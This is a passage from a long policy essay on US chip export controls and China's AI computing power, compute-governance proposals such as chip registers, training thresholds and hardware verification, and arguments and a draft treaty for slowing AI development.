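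The new rule threatens remote access more than any other source of computing power. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, said it "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express. A company with chips in its own building is less exposed, because refusing a licence can't switch them off. No one yet knows how many Chinese developers will lose access, because the deadline for existing suppliers is in February 2027.

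### What Huawei and SMIC can make

Estimates of Chinese production differ because analysts disagree about what limits it. In 2025 Kessler told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026, roughly twice its 2025 output. Each 910C has about three-quarters of an H100's rated speed, so 600,000 would match the rated speed of around 450,000 H100s.

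In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), written for the Council on Foreign Relations, the former American official Chris McGuire argued that even on generous assumptions Huawei would produce only about 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and a smaller share in 2027. The two accounts can both be right, because Huawei's output can double and still shrink relative to Nvidia's if Nvidia's grows faster.

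Much of Huawei's early output also depended on foreign factories. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million Ascend processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating) for Huawei through intermediaries. Each 910C uses two dies, so these would be enough for about a million chips. Moolenaar wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick in December 2025 that Huawei had advanced by obtaining Taiwanese and Korean parts through shell companies and that its next chip would probably be a step backwards, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*. Moolenaar wanted tighter controls, but the silicon that analysts found in Huawei's chips supports his claim about where the parts came from.

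SMIC has to replace that supply without EUV machines. It prints fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times with older equipment, which adds steps and ruins more chips. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that close to 40 per cent of Huawei's newest AI chips worked, up from about 20 per cent a year earlier. A private company might give up if more than half its chips failed, but a state that wants its own supply can pay for the waste.

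Memory may be the tighter limit. SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that CXMT, China's main maker of memory chips, could produce about two million HBM stacks in 2026. Each of Huawei's 910C chips takes eight stacks, so that would supply about 250,000 chips, less than half of Huawei's plan. The rest of the memory would have to come from stockpiles. The seven million stacks that Samsung shipped to China just before the memory controls would be enough for about 875,000 chips, or more than a year of Huawei's planned production.

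A Chinese EUV machine would remove the biggest obstacle, but it will not be ready soon. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype with help from former ASML engineers. The prototype generated extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The government aimed to reach that stage by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

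To replace foreign chips, China needs developers who want its own chips as well as the capacity to make them. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* (2026) surveyed the 4,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face and found that Zhipu was the only notable laboratory on record as having trained on Huawei's Ascend chips. Others may have done so, since many developers disclose nothing about their hardware. Adoption is faster for inference. *The AI Chip War Just Split In Two* (rokosbas, 2026) cites reports from April that DeepSeek's V4 would run on Ascend chips and that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered hundreds of thousands of them. V4's weights carry Blackwell patterns, but that is consistent with the reports, since a developer can train a model on one kind of chip and serve it on another. DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 on Huawei's Ascend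 950 in 2027, which would be a much harder test of Huawei's chips than inference.

ByteDance's recruitment suggests it is preparing both to keep using Nvidia chips and to rely on them less. One job described in Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* is for an expert in making models run faster with Nvidia's software, while another suggests the company is trying to combine chips from different makers.

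### The total against American computing power

| Source | Best available estimate | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Bought before or just outside the limits | Most of about 800,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025; three million RTX cards ordered in 2026 | How many of the cards Nvidia will deliver, and how fast they are |
| Licensed | Roughly 100,000 H200s by October 2026 | Whether another 600,000 in Hong Kong will get in |
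| Smuggled | About 140,000 chips in 2024 | Range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Rented abroad | Up to a quarter of the Chinese total by the end of 2026 | The effect of the November rule |
| Made in China | Within the 800,000 for 2025; up to 450,000 more H100-equivalents in 2026 | Memory and yields |

If smugglers moved as many chips in 2025 as CNAS estimated for 2024, and each chip was as fast as an H100, Chinese companies would have had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents at home at the end of 2025. If rented machines already made up a quarter of their total, the total was about 1.4 million. Epoch AI places 72 per cent of the computing power sold since 2022 in the United States, which comes to around 11.5 million H100-equivalents, or about eight times the Chinese total.

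The advantage over Chinese companies would be about 14 to one with almost no smuggling or renting, and three to one if the figure of two million smuggled chips is right. The uncertainty is large, but Chinese companies were well behind even on the highest estimate of their computing power. On the middle estimate, all of them together had less than OpenAI alone.

Chinese companies may have struggled even to keep their share of the world's computing power in 2026. If the world total tripled again, as it did in 2025, they needed to add about 1.6 million H100-equivalents to keep openly owning 5 per cent of it. Huawei's full production plan, the licensed H200s and the maximum for all three million RTX cards add up to slightly less than that. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would more than make up the difference.

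### How much difference the controls made

The strongest evidence that the controls deprived China of real capacity is how much Chinese companies tried to buy when the United States let them apply. The 3.4 million chips in their licence applications would provide more than four times all the computing power they openly owned at the end of 2025. Some of that was surely padding, since companies that expect a cut ask for more than they need. But in December 2025 Nvidia had orders for over two million H200s and about 700,000 in stock, and customers went on to pay several times the normal price on the unofficial market.

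Chinese developers themselves say they are short of computing power. In 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that his company's problem had never been money but was the bans on advanced chips. In December 2025 DeepSeek's technical report on its V3.2 model said that the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it had been trained with less computation. A month later Justin Lin, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American companies put far more computing power into research, while his own team used most of what it had to serve customers. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20 per cent or less. Executives have an interest in complaining about controls they want lifted. The technical report is more convincing because admitting a weakness does not help DeepSeek sell the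 model.

People who think the controls backfired can cite Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025), which links the controls to faster Chinese chip production and says that scarcity probably encouraged many of the efficient methods Chinese developers have published. aiproem's *DeepSeek's V4 makes Chinese AI labs look like one mega-lab* adds that open release saves computing power because laboratories short of it can build on one another's work. That would help explain why open-weight models are only months behind the leaders even though their developers have far fewer chips.

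The argument that the controls pushed China to replace American chips with its own can be overstated. China's government wanted a domestic chip industry anyway. It was already subsidising one heavily before the October 2022 rules, and in 2026 it held back American chips that it was free to admit. The controls probably did change how buyers behaved. Alibaba and Tencent had little reason to put up with Huawei's software while they could get all the Nvidia chips they wanted, and an order for hundreds of thousands of Ascend chips gives Huawei money and practice. But the controls on chipmaking tools and memory limit how much of that new demand SMIC and Huawei can meet.

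Both readings can therefore be correct, because they concern different quantities. The controls seem to have held down the total amount of computing power in Chinese hands, probably by millions of H100-equivalents. But they did not stop the best Chinese developers from assembling the few thousand chips that a competitive model needs. The limit on the total is encouraging for anyone who wants to slow AI, though even a small leak can matter. The United States achieved that limit despite inconsistent rules and, according to critics, weak enforcement.

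No one can properly measure the effect of the controls without knowing how many chips Chinese companies would have bought in their absence, and we can't observe a China without controls to find out. Before Trump's decision on the H200, the Institute for Progress estimated that unlimited exports of that chip would reduce the American advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. The range is wide largely because the estimate depends on assumptions about Chinese demand, as well as on how widely developers adopted 4-bit arithmetic.

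European companies are the closest comparison, though a poor one. Mistral could buy any chip it could afford, yet its training runs were still far smaller than the largest ones. But it has much less money than Alibaba or ByteDance, so its record does not show what those two would have done with unlimited H100s.

The H200 chips in Hong Kong warehouses may provide a better test. If the Chinese government let in 600,000 of them at once, researchers could see whether Chinese training runs grew and the lag behind American models shrank over the following year. They would have to account for the rule on rented chips, which would take effect at almost the same time and push the result in the opposite direction.

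## What the compute governance literature proposes and what its critics say

Export controls are only one way for a government to influence AI through chips. Years before the October 2022 rules, researchers had begun to argue that hardware was the part of AI a government could control best. They use the term compute governance for governing AI by controlling computing power or knowing who has it.

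### Hwang and the Oxford workshop

The argument for governing AI through hardware appeared in print in early 2018, when many people still thought AI was too widespread to control. Hwang (2018), in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, accepted much of what Scherer had written about know-how. Researchers published openly, anyone could download the software, and more people were learning to use it, so governments would struggle to control research, software or specialists. Hwang thought hardware was different because a few firms made the chips in large, fixed factories. He expected governments to compete over that supply chain and thought hardware would be easier for regulators to monitor than software or data.

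The Obama administration had already set a small precedent in 2015, when it restricted sales of advanced processors to research sites connected with Tianhe-2, the supercomputer in Scherer's notes. Hwang also noticed that some new methods replaced data with computation, for example by letting a program practise in a simulation or play against itself. Chips would matter more if those methods spread.

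He warned that this means of control might not last, because other new methods learned from fewer examples and might need less computing power. People who worried about losing access to chips would have a reason to invest in those methods. Critics who think the export controls backfired make a similar argument about DeepSeek.

A month before Hwang's paper, Brundage, Avin and colleagues raised the narrower possibility, in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), of building security features into AI chips to prevent copying, restrict access or help auditors check how people had used the chips. Their report grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017. Hwang, then at Google, attended it, as did Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. Brundage and Avin, who chaired the workshop, were among the nineteen people who wrote the fullest statement of the case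 for compute governance in 2024.

### Four properties of computing power

Sastry and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI, argue in their paper that computing power has four properties that make it easier to govern than data, algorithms or finished models. Each property contradicts part of the older premise that computing power was too widespread to control.

| Property | What it means | Claim it contradicts |
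|---|---|---|
| Detectable | Large training runs need big buildings and a lot of electricity | Outsiders cannot see who is doing the work |
| Excludable | Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it | Many can make or buy the hardware |
| Quantifiable | Officials can count chips and measure their speed | There are too many developers to regulate |
| Made by a concentrated supply chain | A few firms dominate several essential steps | Many can make or buy the hardware |

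Computing hardware, unlike know-how, is excludable. A chip working on one person's calculation cannot do someone else's at the same moment, so its owner can ration it. Once a method is public, any number of people can use it at once. Sastry and colleagues don't dispute that know-how spreads, and they give this as a reason to concentrate on hardware.

Quantifiability is the weakest match, because being able to measure computing power doesn't prove that few people can afford it. The paper relies on the rising cost of frontier training to make that case. But measurement lets a law separate a few very large users from everyone else. Sastry and colleagues estimate that AI chips for data centres made up less than 1 per cent of the most advanced chips produced in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips. A rule limited to those chips would not affect the vast majority of the world's computers.

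The paper compares AI chips to uranium, which governments have tracked for decades. Chips are easier to control in one way, because some steps in chipmaking have only one manufacturer, while each of the goods controlled by the main group of nuclear exporters has between 6 and 59. However, chips aren't radioactive, so border guards can't find them with a radiation detector. Published model weights are a bigger problem because they have no close nuclear equivalent. A country with a bomb design still has to produce the fissile material, but someone who downloads a model's weights can skip the training.

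Sastry and colleagues describe three things a government could do through computing power: learn who is building advanced AI, influence who gets the resources to build it, and enforce rules. Their list of possible uses includes changing the overall pace of AI progress. They disagreed among themselves about which of the ideas, if any, were desirable, and described many of them as exploratory.

They also explain that control would weaken as methods improved and training spread to more sites, and that some dangerous models need little computing power. Control would also do little to stop people from modifying a published model. Researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with $200 and one GPU.

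The paper recommends exempting small-scale computing and reviewing the rules at least once a year, to limit the harm that the controls themselves could do. It also recommends using controls on development only to prevent harms too large for anyone to pay compensation for afterwards.

### Registers of chips and reports of their use

The most direct proposal is a register that follows each AI chip from the factory to the data centre:

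1. The manufacturer gives the chip an identity that is hard to forge and enters it in the register.
2. Everyone who sells or resells the chip reports the new owner.
3. Inspectors visit data centres and check that the chips are where the register says they are.
4. If a chip is missing, investigators start with its last registered owner.

No international register of this kind exists. The United States has parts of one in its export licences and in the monthly reports that the November 2026 rule requires from some American companies. It is still unclear how to mark chips cheaply without damaging them. One idea is to identify each chip by the tiny differences that arise during manufacturing.

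*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that a government regulating its own companies might only need to watch data centres, but that countries checking on one another should track the chips, since a state might build a secret site. It counts fewer than 20 factories that a monitor would have to watch to track new chips. *The Closing Window* (2026) judges that tracking new chips is considerably easier than tracking those that firms have already sold. A register that began now would therefore lack some of the chips already sold, including many of the 3.4 million that Epoch AI could not assign to a large owner.

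Koopmanschap and Barten compared the measures in eight proposals for international agreements. They conclude that finding hidden chips is the first task to become impossible as dangerous AI comes to need less computing power. They say satellites reliably find sites above 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. If methods improve only threefold a year, then after two years 10,000 H100s would be enough to match Grok 4. Sales records and whistleblowers could reveal some smaller sites, but a small site has fewer employees who might talk.

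Reporting on chip use is closer to ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms from deployable to speculative, and rates cloud companies' billing records as deployable. These companies already know which chips a customer rents, for how long and how the chips are connected. A regulator could require them to verify each large customer's identity, add up the customer's use and report any total above a set amount.

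Software can also use signs such as power draw and network traffic to guess what the customer is doing. In tests that Ansari cites, one such program recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. Nobody in those tests was trying to disguise their work, and there has been no systematic test against people who do. A customer could also divide a training run among several cloud companies, none of which would see the total.

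### Compute thresholds in law

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set several in October 2023. The European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act later used compute thresholds too.

| Law | Threshold | Main duties | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order (2023) | 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Tell the government about training runs and share safety test results | Revoked in January 2025 |
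| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ FLOP | Assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents | Duties in force since August 2025 |
| California SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ FLOP, including later fine-tuning | Publish safety plans and report critical incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act (signed 2025) | 10²⁶ FLOP | Similar to California's | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The American order also required companies to report any large computing cluster that was in a single data centre and had fast connections between its machines. The threshold was 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 50,000 H100s at their 8-bit speed. A cluster of that size running at a third of its top speed would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 35 days.

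These thresholds were meant to spare small developers. Sastry and colleagues say that renting enough computing power for 10²⁶ FLOP would have cost at least $100 million in early 2024. That figure understates the cost because they calculated it using the compute for GPT-4, which is a fifth of 10²⁶ FLOP. At the chip speed and rental price they assume, 10²⁶ FLOP would have cost about $520 million.

None of the four laws caps the size of a training run. They require developers to provide information and do safety work, so they would slow a developer only by the time this takes, or if what it revealed led someone to intervene. Ansari also points out that regulators rely on the developers' own figures. No jurisdiction has set up an independent technical check that the reported compute is correct or that developers have disclosed every run.

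A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated in two ways. As the largest runs grow, more models cross it, including many that are no longer near the frontier. Twelve developers had passed the European threshold by mid-2025, and Ansari cites a recommendation to raise it to 10²⁶. Better methods also allow a model to stay below the threshold while being as capable as models above it. Raising the threshold fixes the first problem but makes the second worse. The European Commission can change its threshold, but the Act contains no formula for doing so automatically.

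### How inspectors could check a training run

Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard University, proposed a way to check developers' claims in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). (Chinchilla is the DeepMind model.) His scheme works roughly like this:

1. From time to time, each AI chip records a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory. The fingerprint is a short number that would almost certainly be different if the weights were different, and it doesn't reveal them.
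2. The developer keeps a record of each training run, including the data, the settings and copies of the weights saved along the way.
3. Inspectors read the fingerprints on a random sample of chips and ask the developer to show which recorded run each came from.
4. On a computer that both sides trust, the inspectors repeat parts of the run and check that they lead from one saved copy to the next.

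Sampling makes this practical. If a fraction *p* of the chips has worked on an undeclared run and inspectors check *n* chips at random, the chance that they pick at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose a country has a million registered chips and a company secretly uses 10,000 of them, or 1 per cent. Inspectors who checked 300 chips at random would have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one that the company had used, and they would catch it if that chip had kept a fingerprint from the run. The scheme needs a good register, because inspectors can't sample chips they don't know about.

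Repeating a training run may also not give identical weights, even if the developer is honest, because of small differences in how chips round numbers. Inspectors therefore have to accept a close match, and a dishonest developer might be able to exploit the allowed difference.

Developers could keep the necessary records today, but the complete system is only a proposal. Ansari lists cryptographic proof of training among the mechanisms that are least mature and that a treaty would need most.

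### Location checks, meters and locks on chips

A chip could help to prove its location. A trusted server sends it a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key stored inside it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away but can't make the signal travel faster. But the smuggler could extract the key and put it in another machine near the server.

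Location checks are among the more advanced ideas. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software that could indicate which country its chips were in. Installation was optional, so the software would help an honest company find stolen chips but would not by itself expose a smuggler.

A meter would count the operations a chip performs. Nvidia's H100 already has such counters to help engineers find faults, but users can reach them through the chip's basic control software. Ansari considers them the weakest option against someone determined to cheat. One alternative would put thousands of small security blocks on each chip. Each block would hold an allowance that shrank as the chip calculated, and the chip would need a new licence when the allowance ran out. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of those on an H100.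 Another design would put a single guard processor in a sealed case with the AI chip and make all data pass through it. The guard would be easier to protect, but it might slow the chip, and anyone who broke into it would defeat the whole system.

Sastry and colleagues describe other locks. One would stop or slow a chip when its digital licence expired. Another would block a very large run until several parties had signed their approval. A third would let a chip communicate quickly only with an approved group of other chips, to stop people from assembling a large cluster. This third lock looks less useful now that DiLoCo and similar methods can train a model with far less communication.

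Most of these meters and locks exist only as designs. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop a full system and another four years to get it into enough chips. Had they started in April 2026, when the review appeared, it would have been in enough chips between late 2031 and 2034. By then the supply chain may be less concentrated.

Chips already in use would lack the new functions. Their share of the total would shrink, but those still working would be enough for many training runs the size of Grok 4's.

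Locks may not need to be perfect. Ansari proposes the standard that nuclear inspectors use, under which tampering must leave evidence. This would work in a data centre that inspectors visit, but not for a smuggled chip, because no inspector would see the broken seal.

### Training compute as a measure of danger

Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, criticized the thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between training compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Newer small models often outperform older ones many times their size, and developers can improve a model after its main training run with better data, with tools, or with more computation when it answers. She considered the thresholds of the time shortsighted and likely to fail. If governments kept them, she thought they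 should adjust the numbers as the field changed and combine compute with other measures of risk.

Gupta and Reddie argue that governments chose compute despite these weaknesses because it suits the way agencies work. Officials write export controls as numerical limits, enforce them by licensing shipments, and check compliance by inspecting equipment. They can count chips at a port, but they can't easily measure a buyer's intentions or what someone will do with a finished model. In their account, policymakers slid from the reasonable idea that frontier research needs a lot of computing power to treating computing power as a measure of how dangerous a system is.

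Gupta and Reddie think the confusion also makes policy unstable. The US government never defined the "weaponization" it wanted to prevent, so it didn't have to show that the danger had fallen before it dropped the AI Diffusion Rule or allowed sales of the H200. The debate became a negotiation about industry and trade. They propose defining weaponization by what a system can do and what people intend to do with it, along with regularly updated tests of dangerous abilities.

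A definition might have made those reversals harder to justify, but probably would not have prevented them. The 2022 rules named military uses as their target, but a later president was still free to give chip sales more weight.

Supporters of thresholds can concede much of the criticism. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that training compute should be a first filter that picks out models for closer examination, and shouldn't by itself decide what their developers must do. A regulator can use it before a model exists, but can test for dangerous abilities only afterwards. Sastry and colleagues likewise consider compute a good rough guide to the risk from general frontier models but a poor one for specialised systems. The American order set a lower limit for biological models to address this, although AlphaFold would have fallen below even that limit.

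This is a good defence of a reporting rule, but a weaker defence of a rule that treats every model below the threshold as safe. As with the small military models, the criticism is weaker against controls meant to slow frontier AI development, because those controls don't depend on computing power being a measure of harm.

### The growing use of computing power to run models

The thresholds in these laws count the computing power used for training but not for inference, which is already a very large use. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a third of what training takes. So inference overtakes training once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. For DeepSeek-V3, that would be about 44 trillion tokens. A service with 100 million daily users, each using 10,000 tokens a day, would reach that total in just over six weeks.

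Developers can also make a model more capable by letting it reason for longer before it answers. Producing a hundred times as many tokens on a difficult problem takes about a hundred times as much computing power, none of which counts towards a training threshold. Two models with the same training compute may therefore differ greatly in what they can do, depending on how much their users can spend.

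This weakens thresholds more than it weakens control over chips, since training and inference both need hardware. A company that can't get enough chips can't run a million copies of its model or let each one reason for hours. But inference is easier than training to divide among small sites, so satellites and limits on connections between chips would do less to control it.

It also makes monitoring harder. Sastry and colleagues suggest that inspectors could distinguish inference from training because a site that serves customers has constant internet traffic. But generating a model's attempts during reinforcement learning looks much like inference, and it used most of the computing power for INTELLECT-2. An inspector who saw only that part of the work might think the site was answering customers' questions.

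### Surveillance and concentrated power

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that an agency monitoring AI chips for forbidden training might gain extensive access to information about companies and the public, and perhaps control over what they may do with AI. Even an honest agency would attract spies and hackers. A leak could also speed up AI development if it showed companies how their competitors had achieved a breakthrough.

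Americans have objected before to chips that give the government access. In 1993 the Clinton administration promoted the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls but let officials obtain the key. Civil liberties groups and much of the industry opposed it, a researcher found a serious flaw, and the government abandoned it within a few years.

Control over computing power could also strengthen those who already have the most. Sastry and colleagues worry that powerful companies would use the regulator for their own ends, and that a party with a veto over large training runs could block useful work. Gupta and Reddie add that large firms can afford secure buildings and compliance staff, while small laboratories often can't. Poorer countries may rent AI from abroad because the rules keep them from building their own.

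Better technology could reduce the intrusion. If a chip can send inspectors a reliable yes or no on whether a calculation followed the rules, they may not need to see the company's data. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* also explores designs that would protect privacy and avoid putting all the power in one place. These protections depend on the same immature hardware as the controls, so a government in a hurry would probably have to use cruder methods. The regime that Koopmanschap and Barten consider technically sufficient puts every AI chip covered by an agreement in a facility monitored by cameras and, at first, by inspectors with continuous physical access.

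Exempting small computers from monitoring protects ordinary people only as long as dangerous AI needs large ones. As methods improve, a government must either extend its monitoring to smaller machines or accept that some dangerous systems will escape it. Readers of Christiano's 2016 post were already arguing about this choice. Sastry and colleagues would leave the small machines alone. Like Pilz and colleagues, they would use the time before dangerous AI reaches those machines to prepare defences, developing them on the large, regulated machines.

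## Whether control over chips makes it possible to slow AI

Chips turned out to be much easier to control than Scherer expected in 2016. But that control would slow AI only if the governments and companies that hold it wanted a slowdown. They would also have to deal with the millions of chips already installed, let rivals check one another, and keep the limit effective as training methods improve.

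### How opinion changed after 2022

In 2022, even people who expected AI to be catastrophic still assumed that computing power was too widespread to control. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote that the world couldn't just decide not to build advanced AI "because GPUs are everywhere" and researchers kept publishing better algorithms. He expected five other developers to be able to destroy the world two years after the first one could.

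Katja Grace quoted him that December in a note to *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022). In the essay, she complained that people worried about extinction had dismissed slowing AI almost without thinking about it, and she collected their reasons. They thought that a slowdown in the United States would give the lead to less careful countries, and that getting the whole world to cooperate was hopeless. Some said regulators didn't understand AI, or that years of effort would produce only a short delay.

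Grace replied that countries often hold back valuable technologies, including nuclear power and human cloning, often without a treaty. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. She argued that regulators can slow a technology without understanding it, and that even a delay of a year or two would be worthwhile. But a country that gives up cloning doesn't fall behind in war, so these examples are weaker evidence against McGinnis's first reason for thinking a ban would fail, which was military rivalry.

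Her answer to the arms race objection is more useful here. In one of her simple games, two players each decide whether to build powerful AI, which costs one unit. If anyone builds it, there is a 50 per cent chance that it destroys everything and both players lose ten. If they survive and only one of them built it, that player takes ten from the other. A player can expect these results on average:

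| | The other builds | The other holds back |
|---|---|---|
| You build | −6 | −1 |
| You hold back | −10 | 0 |

If the chance of disaster, *p*, is between 45 and 90 per cent, each player does best by copying the other. Building alone gives 9 − 20*p*, which is worse than the zero from both holding back when *p* is above 45 per cent. If the other player is building, joining in gives −1 − 10*p*, which is better than the −10 from holding back when *p* is below 90 per cent. In this range, two players who could see each other holding back would both be content to do so. Below 45 per cent, each player prefers to build whether or not the other does, and an agreement would need penalties as well as inspections.

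Grace says the numbers are invented, and the real thresholds could be anywhere. But the game shows that having a rival doesn't by itself make racing sensible. It also shows that players act on how dangerous they think AI is, so leaders who put the risk at 5 per cent will race even if it is really 60 per cent.

In 2023 Yudkowsky called on governments to shut down the large GPU clusters, track GPUs, and cap the computing power anyone could use to train a model. The cap would fall over time to offset better algorithms, and it would apply to militaries too. His view of the facts may not have changed since 2022, when he wrote that restraint by the leading developers would only delay disaster unless progress in hardware and software stopped worldwide. His 2023 proposal was an attempt to bring about that worldwide stop.

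The idea then gained support outside this small circle. In late 2025 the Center for AI Safety reported that more than 50,000 people had signed a call to prohibit superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at every intellectual task).

### What a worldwide limit would have to cover

MIRI researchers worked out what such a prohibition might look like. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition of countries. Its main provisions are:

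- *Training*: nobody may use more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- *Existing models*: further training of a model that already exists may not use more than 10²³ FLOP.
- *Existing chips*: within 120 days, each country moves every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into facilities that it has declared and that others can inspect.
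- *New chips*: inspectors follow them from the factory to a declared data centre, and the two leading governments may limit yearly production.
- *Research*: governments ban research that would make general AI more capable.

This limit is very strict. Grok 4 used about 500 times the permitted compute, and DeepSeek-V3 used about three times. The volunteers who trained Covenant-72B would have stayed under the cap but would have needed the inspectors' approval. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that could stay outside the system, would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues believed the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but said the political will didn't exist.

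Existing chips would be hard to find only at the smaller sites. Like Koopmanschap and Barten, Scher and colleagues think that sites with about 10,000 H100s or more can probably be found. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. The smuggled chips in China, and the millions that Epoch AI couldn't trace to a large owner, show that finding the small sites would take a lot of work.

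New, monitored chips would soon make the missing ones unimportant for a policy that only aims to delay the frontier, but not for a fixed cap. If inspectors missed 10,000 H100s, about one in 1,600 of the world's H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, those chips could complete a run of 5.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days on the assumptions used earlier. That is 56 times the cap. Scher and colleagues therefore insist on tracking down old chips, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, however small their share of the total.

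Rivals have inspected each other's most sensitive sites before. Under the 1991 START treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) carried out hundreds of on-site inspections in the first few years. International inspectors monitor over 700 nuclear facilities today. The tools for checking what AI chips are doing are immature, so the draft would give inspectors continuous physical access at first. Neither country has agreed to anything like that for data centres.

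The most serious problem for the cap is that methods keep improving, and the evidence since 2018 has made this problem look worse. At the rates given earlier, from threefold to sixteenfold a year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP two years from now would achieve as much as a run of between 9 × 10²⁴ and 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP today. The upper figure is about half of what Grok 4 used. Governments could keep lowering the cap, as Yudkowsky proposed, but Scher and colleagues point out that this would eventually require monitoring ordinary home computers, which they consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

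This is why they want to restrict research, even though they call doing so controversial and normally a bad idea. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research, few enough to monitor through interviews and whistleblowers. That seems optimistic, since developing an idea doesn't require a factory and researchers have taken methods from company to company for years. A worldwide cap on compute would still slow AI considerably without the research restrictions, but it would become less effective over time.

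AI systems that do AI research would weaken the cap further. The draft mostly restricts training, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once a system can automate much of AI development, governments would also have to control how people run it. Ten months later, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI had been speeding up progress since the summer. If he is right, a treaty focused on training would already leave out an important part of the problem.

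### Withholding chips from a rival

The American export controls tested something easier than slowing AI for everyone. Withholding chips from a rival keeps a government's own companies ahead and mainly loses them sales, whereas slowing everyone means giving up progress those companies could have made. Even the lost sales were enough to make the Trump administration relax the rules on the H200.

Slowing AI is also a different practical task from restricting exports, since export law barely reaches the chips that American companies already run at home. The United States needs China's consent to inspect Chinese data centres, but not to stop selling China chips. Export controls can also achieve their purpose even if some chips get through, as long as Chinese companies end up with much less computing power than American ones, whereas a worldwide ban on some dangerous AI ability could fail because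 of a few thousand chips in the wrong hands.

Still, a lead over a rival could make it easier to slow down at home. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the American advantage in computing power at about ten to one and argues that the country can adopt safety rules without losing its lead. That is plausible for rules that cause a delay of a few weeks. But if the United States paused completely, Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, they expect the next country to catch up in perhaps two years.

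The lead might last longer than that if China's progress depends on American progress. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would also slow China, partly because American models would be less capable. This fits the evidence on distillation. But Chinese developers have their own computing power and good researchers, so they would probably slow down less than American companies would.

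Withholding chips may also make a mutual slowdown harder to negotiate. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants to keep restricting China's access to chips while asking for international coordination. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the Chinese newspaper Global Times described his proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. American officials would presumably react the same way if China controlled the chips and proposed that everybody slow down.

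### Who wanted to slow down in 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing AI, because the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they didn't ask for a pause. The full text, reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says that companies and countries are under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Christiano had made the same argument about competition years before.

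In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the companies to work together on pacing. They said coordination was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

Amodei published his essay the same month. A pause had made little sense to him in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for anyone to learn from them how to control dangerous ones. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 he thought an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

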